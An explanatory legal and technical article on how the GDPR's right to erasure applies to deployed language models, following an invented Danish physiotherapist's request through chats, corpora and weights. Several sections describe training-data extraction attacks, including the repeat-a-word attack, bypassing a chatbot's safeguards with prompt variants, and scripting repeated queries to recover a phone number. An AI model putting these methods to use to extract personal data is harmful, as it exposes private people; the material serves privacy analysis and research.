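# The right to erasure and deployed language models

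## What does the right to erasure demand, and where does a chatbot keep personal data?

The right to erasure, also called the right to be forgotten, lets people require an organisation to delete the data it holds about them, in circumstances that the law lists. It is in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union (2016) law on how companies, public bodies and other organisations handle personal data. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, such as a name, a medical record or a forum post that others can trace to its writer. The GDPR calls that person the data subject, and it calls the organisation that decides why and how to use the data the controller. National regulators, called data protection authorities, enforce the rules.

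A company can erase a person's data from a customer database by finding the row and deleting it. Erasure is harder to picture for a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model, a program that generates text using billions of numerical parameters called weights. The developer sets the weights by training the model on an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web and some of it about private people. The chatbot can repeat some of the information about those people in its answers.

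The law may soon change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced in October that the member states' governments had agreed a negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that the governments want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. They still have to negotiate the package with the European Parliament, so the provisions described here remain the law as of December 2026.

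### Grounds, exceptions and deadline

Nobody has a right to erasure simply for the asking. Article 17(1) contains six grounds, and at least one of them must apply:

- The controller no longer needs the data for the purposes for which it collected or used them.
- The data subject withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal ground for using the data.
- The data subject objects under Article 21, and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds to continue. (An objection to direct marketing succeeds automatically.)
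- The controller processed the data unlawfully.
- EU or national law obliges the controller to erase the data.
- The controller collected the data when offering an online service to a child.

A case from Malta illustrates the first ground. A vehicle insurer kept the details of someone who had asked for a quotation but never taken out a policy. The Maltese authority found no law requiring the insurer to keep the details and ordered it to delete them.

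The second ground is of little use to a person whose details a developer scraped from the web, because she never gave consent. Most developers rely instead on legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), which allows processing that is necessary for the controller's interests unless the person's own interests or rights outweigh them. Her most promising routes are therefore objection and unlawfulness. She can object by giving reasons relating to her particular situation. The developer must then stop, unless it can demonstrate compelling legitimate grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for legal claims. The unlawfulness ground applies if the developer's interest never outweighed hers. It can also apply if the data concern health, politics or another special category under Article 9, and no exemption in that article covers their use.

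The right to object stops the use of personal data, while the separate right to erasure has the data deleted, though one often leads to the other. Article 16 adds a right to rectification, meaning the correction of inaccurate data, which someone may well prefer if a chatbot generates a false date of birth for them. A clerk can simply overwrite a wrong date in a database, but *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the methods available for models combine erasing the old information with relearning the new. Rectification in a model therefore involves all the difficulties of erasure.

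Even where a ground for erasure applies, Article 17(3) lets the controller keep the data to the extent that it needs them for one of five purposes. Freedom of expression and information matters most for chatbots. The others are legal obligations and public tasks; public health; archiving, research or statistics; and legal claims. The exception for archiving, research or statistics applies only where erasure would probably make the work impossible or seriously impair it. None of the five mentions cost or technical difficulty.

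The words "to the extent" require a judgement about the particular data. The Hungarian authority made one about a video of an altercation involving a person it regarded as an "exceptional public figure" because of their activity in a social movement. It held that the video did not contribute to public debate and served no public interest, and ordered the controller to erase it. A chatbot company that invokes freedom of expression would presumably face the same kind of inquiry, with different results for a minister's voting record and a private citizen's illness.

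Article 17 requires erasure "without undue delay". Under Article 12, the controller must tell the person what it has done within one month of receiving the request. It can take up to two further months if the complexity or number of requests makes this necessary, but it must tell the person about the extension and the reasons for it within the first month. If it refuses the request, it must explain why within a month and tell the person that they can complain to an authority or go to court. The controller cannot charge a fee unless it proves that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive.

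Under Article 5(2), the controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR's principles. A company that reports a deletion should therefore have some way to show that it happened.

### How well do organisations erase ordinary records?

Controllers do not handle erasure requests especially well, judging by the largest recent check. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities agree common guidance, picks one topic a year for its members to examine together. For 2025 it chose erasure, a right that people often exercise and complain about. Thirty-two authorities agreed on a common questionnaire, and each sent it to controllers it chose. Nine authorities ran formal investigations, and the other 23 treated the exercise as fact-finding. The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026), adopted on 10 February 2026, gives the results.

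The authorities contacted 7,943 controllers and 764 answered, 431 of them public bodies. Almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as "average". The sample probably makes compliance look better than it is. Four of the authorities that contacted the most controllers had response rates between 0.6% and 14%, and the EDPB lists the lack of any procedure for erasure requests and the fear of an investigation among the possible reasons. Most respondents had received no erasure request in the previous two years. However, authorities that investigated formally found that controllers usually took requests into account and that their refusals were generally justified.

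The report describes seven recurring problems. Some are due to poor organisation. Seventeen authorities found controllers whose procedures for erasure requests were missing, incomplete or rarely reviewed, and staff often lacked training. Thirteen authorities found that controllers told people too little about the right. A few authorities reported that some controllers, especially small ones, struggled to work out how long they needed to keep which data.

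The remaining problems concern what counts as erasure and when a controller can refuse it:

- Some controllers treated closing an account as erasure. The customer could delete a profile or an app while the company kept the account data in its internal systems.
- Some online newspapers and similar outlets refused requests by citing freedom of expression, without any documented weighing of the interests on both sides.
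- Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups. Many controllers left them out of erasure by default. Others waited for the next backup to overwrite the old one, and with some deletion schedules an authority could hardly tell whether erasure had taken place without undue delay.
- Many controllers anonymised data in place of deleting them. This is acceptable if nobody can identify the person afterwards, but some had only masked part of the record or swapped the name for a code, which does not meet the GDPR's requirements for deletion.

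The action is a useful baseline because it did not concern AI and its respondents were mostly councils, agencies, hospitals, schools and companies with conventional records. They could look up the data, yet a good number still missed copies or mistook hiding data for deleting it.

### How a developer trains and deploys a model

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published a fair amount about its own process, and the main steps are common to the industry.

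1. The developer collects text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* names three sources: the public internet, material from partner companies, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate.
2. It cleans the collection. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) describes excluding known aggregators of personal data and removing duplicates. What remains is the training corpus, and it is vast. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* speaks of trillions of tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one.
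3. It pre-trains the model. Software feeds in a stretch of text, the model computes a prediction of the next token, and the software measures the error and shifts the weights very slightly so that the right token becomes a little more probable. This goes on for months, across the whole corpus.
4. It fine-tunes the model, which means further training on smaller and more carefully chosen material, such as examples of good answers and people's ratings of them. This turns a predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions. Companies that build on someone else's model often fine-tune it again with data of their own.
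5. It deploys the model, copying the finished weights to servers and building a service around them.

Once the model is in service, its weights normally stay fixed, so conversations do not alter them. The model also does not consult its training corpus when it answers, so deleting the entire corpus would not change how the chatbot responds. To produce a reply, the service turns the user's message into tokens, adds any other material it has (earlier messages, stored notes about the user, web pages it has just fetched), and passes all of it through the weights, which generate the reply one token at a time.

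### One request, followed through the service

Hanne Dahl, an invented example, is a physiotherapist in Aarhus. In 2015 a local newspaper covered her quarrel with a former business partner. Some years earlier she had written about her depression on a patients' forum, under her own name. She once asked a chatbot for help with a letter to her insurer about her treatment. Later she types her own name into the same chatbot. The reply mentions the quarrel and the depression, and falsely adds that she lost her licence. She writes to the chatbot's company and asks it to erase everything it has about her.

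Her own account is the easiest part, because its contents are files and database entries attached to a user. According to OpenAI's help page *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*, for example, a chat that a user deletes disappears from view at once and from the company's systems within 30 days, unless "de-identification or legal exceptions apply". The EDPB's findings make the first exception important, because de-identification satisfies the GDPR only if nobody can link the remaining text to her. A letter about one physiotherapist's treatment in one town may identify her even with the name removed.

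Deleting a chat can also leave personal data elsewhere. ChatGPT's memory feature can store facts about a user for later conversations, and these can remain after the original chat is deleted. OpenAI directs users who want to clear a fact completely to the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, the file library and any connected apps. The company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a separately saved file also remains after the chat is deleted. Removing all these records is fiddly but an ordinary deletion problem, and a formal request under Article 17 should spare the user the work, since the duty to erase falls on the controller.

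Other people's chats are harder to deal with. A patient may have pasted one of her emails into the chatbot and asked for a polite reply, leaving her personal data in an account she doesn't know about. The company can search for that text, at least in principle, but it then has to consider the patient's interest in keeping the conversation.

The story of the quarrel may have come from live web search. Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* (2024) reports that OpenAI runs separate crawlers for ChatGPT's search function and for gathering training text, and that it does not use the search crawler to train its models. If the service fetched the newspaper's article when she asked, the original is on the newspaper's server. The newspaper is also a controller, and its natural defence is freedom of expression. The chatbot company could still stop returning that page in response to her name. Search engines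 have handled such requests for years, and the EDPB adopted guidelines on them in 2020. However, Dahl may be unable to tell from the reply alone whether a fact came from web search or from the model's weights, and the remedy depends on which it was.

The forum post is probably in the training corpus, which is stored text that the company can search and cut passages from. The computer scientist Jensen points out in *Data Subject Rights and Machine Learning Models*, a set of slides from 2025, that finding personal data in text takes more than searching for a name. There may be other Hanne Dahls, and the newspaper may call this one only "the physiotherapist" after its first paragraph. Article 11 helps the company a little, because it need not gather extra information merely to identify someone. But if Dahl sends details that identify her, such as the addresses of the pages, her rights apply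 in full and the search becomes short.

Removing the post from the corpus protects her against future models. OpenAI's *Approach to data and AI* explains that the company trains each new generation from scratch on a new dataset, so a passage absent from that dataset cannot shape the new weights. Because the forum is still online, the company must also keep the next crawl from picking the post up again. Removing the post does not change the model now in service, and neither does deleting her own chats if the company has already used them for training.

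The company might also put her name on a filter list, so that the service blocks any answer about her. An entry is easy to delete from the list, but the filter works only while the company stores her name. Filtering also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it is disputable whether it counts as erasure.

### Why the weights are different

A language model's weights contain no separate record for Hanne Dahl. The numbers that help produce a sentence about her depression also help produce sentences about Danish grammar, insurance and everything else the model can write about. Grasshoff and colleagues write that training leaves information in the weights only implicitly. When a database administrator receives an erasure request, they find the entry, delete it and check that it is gone. In a language model, each of these steps is a research problem.

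The first step in erasure is finding the personal data. Grasshoff and colleagues show that a forum post's presence in the training corpus does not establish that the model retained it, because a model has limited capacity, training involves chance, and many passages leave no recoverable trace. A model can also produce statements that were never in its training data, either by combining things that were or by making them up. Dahl's lost licence was made up. No article reported it, so the company has no passage to remove. The model itself has to be assessed, and measuring how much one training example influenced a model remains an open problem.

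The company could ask the chatbot what it can produce about her. Jensen includes this option but notes that the answers are not always complete or accurate. A model that produces nothing when asked one question may produce the post when asked another. The company could instead inspect the weights directly, which Jensen describes as a research field of its own.

Jensen sees two ways to delete the information. The developer can remove her data from the corpus and retrain from the beginning, which is "not likely to happen for LLMs". Or it can train the existing model further to remove the information, which researchers have sometimes found ineffective. Either way, the developer must then show that the information is gone, since the law expects controllers to demonstrate their compliance, but Grasshoff and colleagues report that no standard mechanism exists for verifying this.

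In ordinary record-keeping, the closest thing to weights that a developer cannot edit is a backup that the controller has to preserve whole. The EDPB accepts that altering a backup is not always advisable, but in that case it expects the controller to keep track of erasure requests and apply them, as far as possible, if it ever restores the system. A backup is unused until it is needed, whereas a chatbot uses its weights in every answer, so a developer that cannot edit them has no later point at which to apply the requests. All of this assumes that the weights contain personal data, and European authorities have taken different views on whether they do.

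## Does a trained model contain personal data?

If a trained model contains no personal data, Article 17 does not apply to its weights. Hanne Dahl could still ask the chatbot company to delete her chats, the forum post in its training corpus and any stored answers about her, but the company could leave the model as it is. If the model does contain her data, the company has to remove them unless an exception lets it keep them.

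Under the GDPR, information is personal data only if it relates to a person and that person is identified or identifiable. According to Recital 26, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, only "means reasonably likely to be used" count when deciding whether someone is identifiable. Information that fails either condition is anonymous, and the GDPR does not apply to it.

### The case that models store no personal data

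The fullest statement of this view is *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by the data protection commissioner of Hamburg, a German federal state. It starts with tokens, the fragments into which software splits text. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and none of these fragments is about anybody. "M" begins many other words, and "ogen" occurs in both "personenbezogen" (relating to a person) and "gelogen" (lied).

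Training then adjusts the weights so that, in a suitable context, "Mü" is more likely to be followed by "ller" than by "he", which would make "Mühe", the German word for effort. The authority regards this as a pattern of the language, not as information about Ms Müller. In its view, a model retains only such relations between fragments, abstracted from an enormous amount of text. A chatbot that produces the sentence "Mia Müller has lied" has built it from those relations rather than retrieved it from a record.

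In the legal half of its argument, the authority compares weights with things that the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has accepted as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers, vehicle identification numbers and the coded strings in which advertisers record a user's consent. Each points to a particular person or to something belonging to one. Similarly, a library card that shows only digits is personal data for anyone who can consult the library's database. According to the authority, a weight does not point to anyone in this way, nor does it resemble an encrypted record, because a key restores an encrypted text completely and no key restores a training corpus. It concludes that the information in a model does not relate to anyone, so it does not matter what means of identification a company has.

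The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection, who takes this view, accepts that a company needs a legal ground to train on personal data, and that people can demand access, correction and erasure for what goes into a chatbot and what comes out. In the Commissioner's view, those rights do not extend to the model itself, and data protection law does not cover merely storing a model on a server.

The Danish authority had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) rejected both Hamburg's analysis and the assumption that data protection law always covers a model. That assumption would affect everyone who stores a model on a computer, including the many people who do so without knowing it.

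The argument is weakest where it moves from the fragments to the whole. Any digital text consists of pieces that mean nothing alone, and the letters in a customer database also appear in other words. The question is whether someone can recover the information from the way the pieces are arranged. A model's weights determine the probability of each token given everything before it, which may be thousands of tokens, and not just the probability of "ller" after "Mü". If a user types "Mia Müller, the dentist in Altona, can be reached on", one model might spread its probability over millions of plausible phone numbers, while another might put nearly all of it on the dentist's real one. It would be strange to call the second model's behaviour a pattern of the German language.

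The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection acknowledged that researchers had made fine-tuned models reproduce training data, including information about people, but it doubted that this settled the legal question. It argued that an output may match the training data by coincidence, and that extraction usually takes a targeted attack, which requires expertise, money and a copy of the training data to check the results against. It added that breaking through a developer's safeguards might be a crime in Germany. Some of these claims are about what models and attackers can do, and the evidence on them has grown since July 2024.

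### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

In September 2024, Ireland's DPC asked the EDPB to settle whether trained models contain personal data, because the national authorities had no common position. The EDPB responded that December by adopting *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Under the opinion, nobody may assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and the authorities must assess each model on its own facts.

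The EDPB did not adopt Hamburg's view of what "relates" means. It held that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, and that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters as mathematical objects. What counts is whether anyone can get them out. A model is therefore anonymous only if two likelihoods are both insignificant, for every data subject:

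- the likelihood that someone extracts personal data about people in the training corpus directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods;
- the likelihood that someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

An authority has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain personal data from the model, taking into account the cost, the time and the available technology. The result can differ between an open-weight model, which an unknown number of people can attack with unknown methods, and a model that only a company's employees can reach. Protecting against queries and protecting against direct examination of the weights also require different precautions. For example, a measure that changes a model's outputs may make it harder to obtain personal data by asking, while doing nothing against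 someone who has the weights.

The developer must prove that its model is anonymous, and the proof includes documents on its choice of sources, its training methods and its tests. A successful test is evidence only of resistance to the attacks it covered. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the anonymisation measures worked, it can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. The outcome matters because the GDPR does not apply to the operation of an anonymous model, even if the developer trained it unlawfully.

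The EDPB also described models that cannot be anonymous because their purpose is to provide personal data. Examples include a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to mimic it, and any model designed to respond with personal data from its training when a user asks about a specific person. General chatbots come fairly close to that description, since their developers want them to answer questions about politicians and footballers. The EDPB did not say whether they fall into this category, and the rest of its test concerns models without such a purpose.

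EDPB opinions do not bind courts, but national authorities are supposed to take the utmost account of them. Hamburg's position now looks isolated even in Germany. The federal commissioner's public consultation on AI models (BfDI, 2025) began from the premise that large language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

### Anonymous for whom?

In September 2025 the Court of Justice decided a case that matters for models, although it did not involve them. After a Spanish bank failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. The SRB passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names, and several people complained that nobody had told them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS),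 which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed that Deloitte had received their personal data, and the dispute went to court as EDPS v SRB.

The Court of Justice of the European Union decided that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it, without any need to examine the opinion's purpose or effect (press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025). The Court explains in the judgment that information can relate to someone through its content, purpose or effect, and that any one of these is enough (copy on the legal research site Lexploria). This makes Hamburg's argument harder to sustain, because the authority had stressed that identifiers serve to pick people out, which is a matter of purpose. If a model can reproduce Dahl's account of her depression, the content alone would connect it to her. Hamburg could still reply that the weights contain no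 such content.

The Court held that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The SRB could match the codes to names, so for the SRB the comments remained personal data. They might not have been personal data for Deloitte, provided that it could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters by other means, such as cross-checking. Which organisation's position matters depends on the circumstances. For the duty to tell people who will receive their data, the Court assessed identifiability from the SRB's position when it collected the data.

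A developer may therefore be in a worse position than a company that only uses its model. The developer can check whether a sentence about Dahl came from its training corpus, while a small firm that has only downloaded the weights may be unable to tell a real detail from an invented one.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) apply the ruling to data in general, including AI models. They are still a draft, and the EDPB took comments on them until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, data are anonymous if they contain no record unique to one individual, nobody can link them to other data about the same individual, and nobody can infer anything specific and meaningful about an individual from them. If the data fail any of these three criteria, the assessment continues.

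The inference criterion matters most for models because they usually contain no separate records. An inference is specific if it concerns a single identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must be liable to affect that person's rights or interests and must depend on the data under assessment, not on general knowledge. The EDPB says that prompting a model with additional information to elicit something new about a particular person may violate this criterion.

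The draft also weakens Hamburg's points about the legality of attacks and the effort they take. A legal prohibition normally rules out a method of identification, but not where there is evidence that people are likely to ignore it, for instance because enforcement is poor or comparable breaches have occurred. The EDPB also observes that most documented techniques need limited resources, and it expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost further.

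### Song lyrics in a Munich court

A German court has decided that a model can contain a text, though under copyright law. GEMA, which manages the rights of songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court Munich I found that the lyrics were in the weights of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, reports that the court treated both memorising the lyrics in the model and showing them to a user as acts of reproduction. The German exception for text and data mining covered preparing the training material but not the copies in the model.

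OpenAI accepted that it had trained on the lyrics. GEMA had asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what a song's words were or how its first verse went. The court compared the answers with the originals and thought the lyrics were too long and complex to have appeared by chance. OpenAI objected that a user can provoke a model into producing anything. As proof, it offered a prompt with thirteen riddles whose answers together formed lines from two of the songs. The court thought this only showed how different GEMA's questions were from a provocation.

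OpenAI also argued, much as Hamburg had, that no identifiable set of data in the model embodied the lyrics, because a particular sequence of words becomes probable only when someone enters a prompt. The judges replied that copyright law does not require an identifiable set, and that it was enough that the model could generate token sequences that recognisably reproduced the lyrics. An MP3 file is a copy of a song even though compression discards some of the sound, and some image files scatter the information about a picture throughout the file. In a judgment published in 2026, a Bavarian court likewise prohibited the operator of a music generator from storing songs in Germany in its model's parameters.

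*GEMA v OpenAI* does not show that weights contain personal data. The EU's copyright directive protects against reproduction "in any form", and the court did not need to consider identifiable people or the likelihood of extraction. Famous lyrics also appear on many websites, unlike a post on a patients' forum. The guest post *Lost in (incidental) memorization* criticises the court for relying on short fragments, such as a chorus of 25 words, and argues that a model can reproduce a work without storing it. The law firm summary *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. If the judgment stands, it will still be harder to argue that information cannot be in a model because it is spread across billions of numbers.

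### How much do models memorise?

The Munich court cited research that goes back to *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), in which Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues studied GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. They generated 600,000 samples of text from the model, used statistical measures to pick out 1,800 that looked memorised, and checked these against the web and, with OpenAI's help, the training corpus. They confirmed 604 as verbatim training text. Of these, 78 contained individuals' names or contact details, and one gave a person's name, email address, phone number, fax number and postal address. Some of the memorised passages appeared in only one training document, though often many times within it.

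In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) studied what makes memorisation more likely. They gave a family of open-weight models the beginnings of passages from their training corpus and counted how often the models reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. Exact matches were more common with larger models, passages that occurred more often in the corpus and longer beginnings. The largest model they tested in that family, with six billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of its corpus. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that models generated a sequence that occurred ten times in the corpus about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. Removing duplicates, as OpenAI does, therefore protects people more than one might expect.

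These early experiments left open whether an outsider could extract anything from a commercial chatbot, which is trained to hold a conversation rather than simply continue a text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT by telling it to repeat a single word forever. After a while the model stopped repeating the word and produced other text, some of it copied from its training data. With $200 of queries they collected more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, which they verified against nine terabytes of web text. About 17% of the outputs they checked for personal information contained memorised personal information. OpenAI has since blocked the technique.

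The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection objected that this experiment's $200 cost covered only the queries, and not the expertise, the working time or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. That is a fair objection to the figure but a weaker one to the finding, because once researchers have published a method, others need much less expertise to use it.

The measurements of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern books, which are easy to check and central to copyright litigation. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, cut books into passages of 100 tokens. They entered the first 50 and calculated from the weights the probability that the model would produce exactly the next 50. For Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, this probability exceeded one half for 42% of the first Harry Potter book. Reaching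 one half over 50 tokens requires an average probability of about 98.6% per token. The model could reproduce little of most other books. An earlier Llama model of nearly the same size had memorised only about 4% of Harry Potter, so size alone does not explain the difference.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) then tested commercial systems in *Extracting books from production language models*. They entered the opening of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and then repeatedly asked the chatbot to go on. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 produced 77% and 70% of the first Harry Potter book in long, nearly verbatim stretches, though the researchers made no attempt to bypass their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first, but reproduced about 96% after the researchers bypassed its safeguards by trying many variants of the prompt. GPT-4.1 needed far more attempts and stopped after 4%. Newer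 models have since replaced all four, and developers can block known methods, so the percentages are weak evidence about the chatbots of December 2026. The results do show that safeguards against reproducing training text differed greatly between companies, and that training text remained in the models' weights despite those safeguards.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to an ordinary person's data, because Harry Potter is all over the web, in whole and in quotations, while Dahl's forum post may have entered the corpus only once. There is also a physical limit to what a model can store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated it at about 3.6 bits per parameter by training models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so any success must come from memorisation. If that figure holds for a model with 70 billion parameters,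 the model could store about 31 gigabytes, a tiny fraction of its tens of terabytes of training text. But 31 gigabytes is also enough for about a billion names with phone numbers. Dahl's post is therefore probably not in the model, but she cannot tell from the limit whether it is.

The capacity estimate is one reason legal scholars and computer scientists can disagree about the same research. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025), in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, accept that most models memorise perhaps only a very small portion of their training data, but still conclude that models can be personal data. That seems right under the EDPB's test, which requires the likelihood of extracting personal data to be insignificant for every data subject. A model that can reproduce one person's address would fail, even if the average person's data is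 safe.

### A fact is not a quotation

These experiments counted passages that models reproduced word for word or nearly so. Exact copies are convenient to study because a researcher can prove they came from the corpus. But the GDPR protects personal data however it is worded. If ten web pages mention in different words that Dahl is a physiotherapist in Aarhus, a model may learn to connect her name with the profession and the city without being able to recite any of the pages. Searching its outputs for copied sentences would then find nothing, even though the model could answer a question about her correctly. Deleting one of the ten pages from the corpus would probably not change the answer.

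Staufer (2025) tested for such connections in *What Should LLMs Forget?*. The test takes a true fact about a person from the public database Wikidata, puts it into several differently worded sentences, and checks whether the model assigns the true value a higher probability than false alternatives. Across 200 people and 15 models with between 410 million and 70 billion parameters, the association between people and facts was stronger in larger models and for people with a greater presence on the web. Everyone in the sample had a Wikidata entry, so the result is better evidence about minor public figures than about private individuals.

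Correct answers about little-known people are harder to interpret. Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, found that GPT-4o was at least 60% accurate on 11 kinds of detail about ordinary users, including gender, hair colour and languages. This does not show that the model had stored 11 facts about each user, because some of these details can be guessed from a name. Someone who reads the name Hanne Dahl, for example, would probably guess that she is a woman, speaks Danish and may well have fair hair.

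The EDPB gives the example of someone who reads "Green is a popular colour" and infers that Connor may like green. The inference is personal data about Connor, but the statement is not, because the inference rests on knowledge about people in general. To determine whether an inference depends on a particular person's data, the EDPB suggests tracing how it was made. Where that is impossible, one can compare two versions of the data, one made from the full set and one without the person's records. If the inference works equally well with both, it does not depend on that person.

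Applying this definition to a language model means training it twice, once with Dahl's data and once without, and asking both models about her. If only the model trained on her data connects her with depression, that model contains information about her. The definition is clear, but the test is impractical because no developer will repeat months of training for each person who makes a request. The EDPB lets the developer show instead that general knowledge would have been enough to make the inference. That may work for hair colour, but not for a phone number, which can't be inferred from general knowledge.

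### One chance in a thousand

Suppose that Dahl's private phone number was in the training corpus. When someone asks the chatbot for it, the model usually declines or produces a wrong number, but in one answer out of a thousand it gives the right one. Write *p* for this probability, so *p* = 0.001. The chance that a given answer does not reveal the number is 1 − *p*, or 0.999. If the answers are independent of one another, the chance that none of *n* answers reveals it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one does is therefore

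1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For 1,000 answers this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and for 3,000 answers it is 95%. The table also gives results for smaller probabilities.

| Probability per answer | 100 answers | 1,000 answers | 1,000,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.00001% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation to measure memorisation. The usual test gave a model one attempt, in which it always chose the most probable next token, so it missed text that would have appeared after several tries. With an open-weight model, anyone can calculate the probability of a sequence without sampling answers, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. A number made of four tokens, each with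 a probability of 0.18, has a probability of about one in a thousand.

If the model gives Dahl's number once in a thousand answers, a user who asks once will almost certainly not get it, but a person with a short script can ask 1,000 times. If an answer takes 50 tokens and a million tokens cost $10, that costs 50 cents. The EDPB sets no threshold for an insignificant likelihood and states only that it need not be zero. It follows the Court of Justice in treating a likelihood as insignificant where identification is impossible in practice or takes a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour. On that reading, the probability matters because it determines the effort. At one in a billion and the same price, a 63% chance of seeing the number would cost about $500,000, which few people would spend on a physiotherapist's phone number.

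Even if the number appears in the 1,000 answers, the attacker still has to know which one is hers, and the answers may contain several hundred different numbers. The EDPB gives the example of an attempt to infer salaries that succeeds for one employee, but the attacker cannot tell which employee. It does not count this as effective identification. Hamburg similarly insists that attackers need the training data to verify what they extract.

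But an attacker might be able to identify the real number by asking many times and counting the answers. Danish phone numbers have eight digits, so a random guess is correct once in 100 million times. The model in this example is 100,000 times better than that, so the real number would appear about ten times in 10,000 answers. If the wrong answers were scattered at random, hardly any would appear twice, and the attacker could pick the most frequent number. This would be harder if the model also favoured a wrong number, such as that of Dahl's old clinic, but the attacker could still call the three or four most frequent numbers.

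The probability also depends on the prompt. In the 2022 experiments, prompting with a longer piece of the original text made the rest easier to extract, so someone who already has the first half of the forum post might raise the probability from one in a thousand to one in two. A developer that reports a low probability has measured it only for the prompts it tried. This is presumably why the EDPB wants to know how, by whom and to what extent the developer tested its model, and why it holds a public model to a higher standard of resistance to attack than one that only employees can use. A chatbot company can limit how many questions a user may ask, which reduces *n*, but no such limit applies to someone who has downloaded the weights.

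### Does a falsehood count?

The claim that Dahl lost her licence was made up, and other people have complained to the authorities about similar fabrications. The answer she saw is fairly clearly personal data, because the GDPR's definition covers false information as well as true. Otherwise the right to rectification would make no sense. The EDPB expressly mentions inaccurate personal data that a model produces by statistical inference. Even the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection accepts that people can demand correction of chatbot output that is wrong about them and, where a ground applies, its erasure.

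It is harder to tell whether the falsehood is also in the weights, but asking the same question a hundred times helps. If 80 of the answers mention the lost licence, the weights make that claim about Dahl highly probable, and it is as stable as many true facts the model learned from the web. If one answer has her losing her licence, another going bankrupt and a third winning an award, the model is filling gaps with whatever sounds plausible, and it contains no particular false claim about her to delete.

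Even the stable falsehood does not necessarily come from Dahl's data. A model trained without any mention of her might produce the same story whenever a user asked about a physiotherapist and a quarrel with a business partner, because press reports of such quarrels often end with a lost licence. Under the EDPB's comparison of the two versions, the story would then rest on general knowledge, like Connor's liking for green. But if only the model trained on the newspaper article and the forum post invented the lost licence, by connecting the quarrel to the illness, the falsehood would depend on her data, and there would be a good argument that the weights contain information relating to her.

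This produces an odd result for people who were never in the training corpus. Both conditions in the EDPB's test concern people whose data the developer used for training. A chatbot can do just as much damage to someone else by inventing a criminal record for a name that a user typed in. That false answer is personal data, but the model contains no data about the person to erase under Article 17.

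The Munich case also involved false attribution. The chatbot altered some of the lyrics, and GEMA argued that attributing the altered versions to the songwriters violated their general right of personality under German law. The court dismissed that part of the claim, but it was not applying the GDPR, so Dahl's position does not depend on the ruling.

If the answer counts as personal data but the weights don't, the company has erased the personal data it held about her once it deletes the answer from its logs. The unchanged model is just as likely as before to output that she lost her licence when someone else asks.

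## What would regulators accept as erasure from a model?

A developer that accepts that its model contains Hanne Dahl's data still has to work out what erasing it would involve. The GDPR doesn't define erasure. It lists "erasure or destruction" among the things a controller can do with data, which suggests that the two differ and that a controller can erase information without destroying whatever holds it. For a model, the possible measures therefore range from blocking an answer to deleting the weights.

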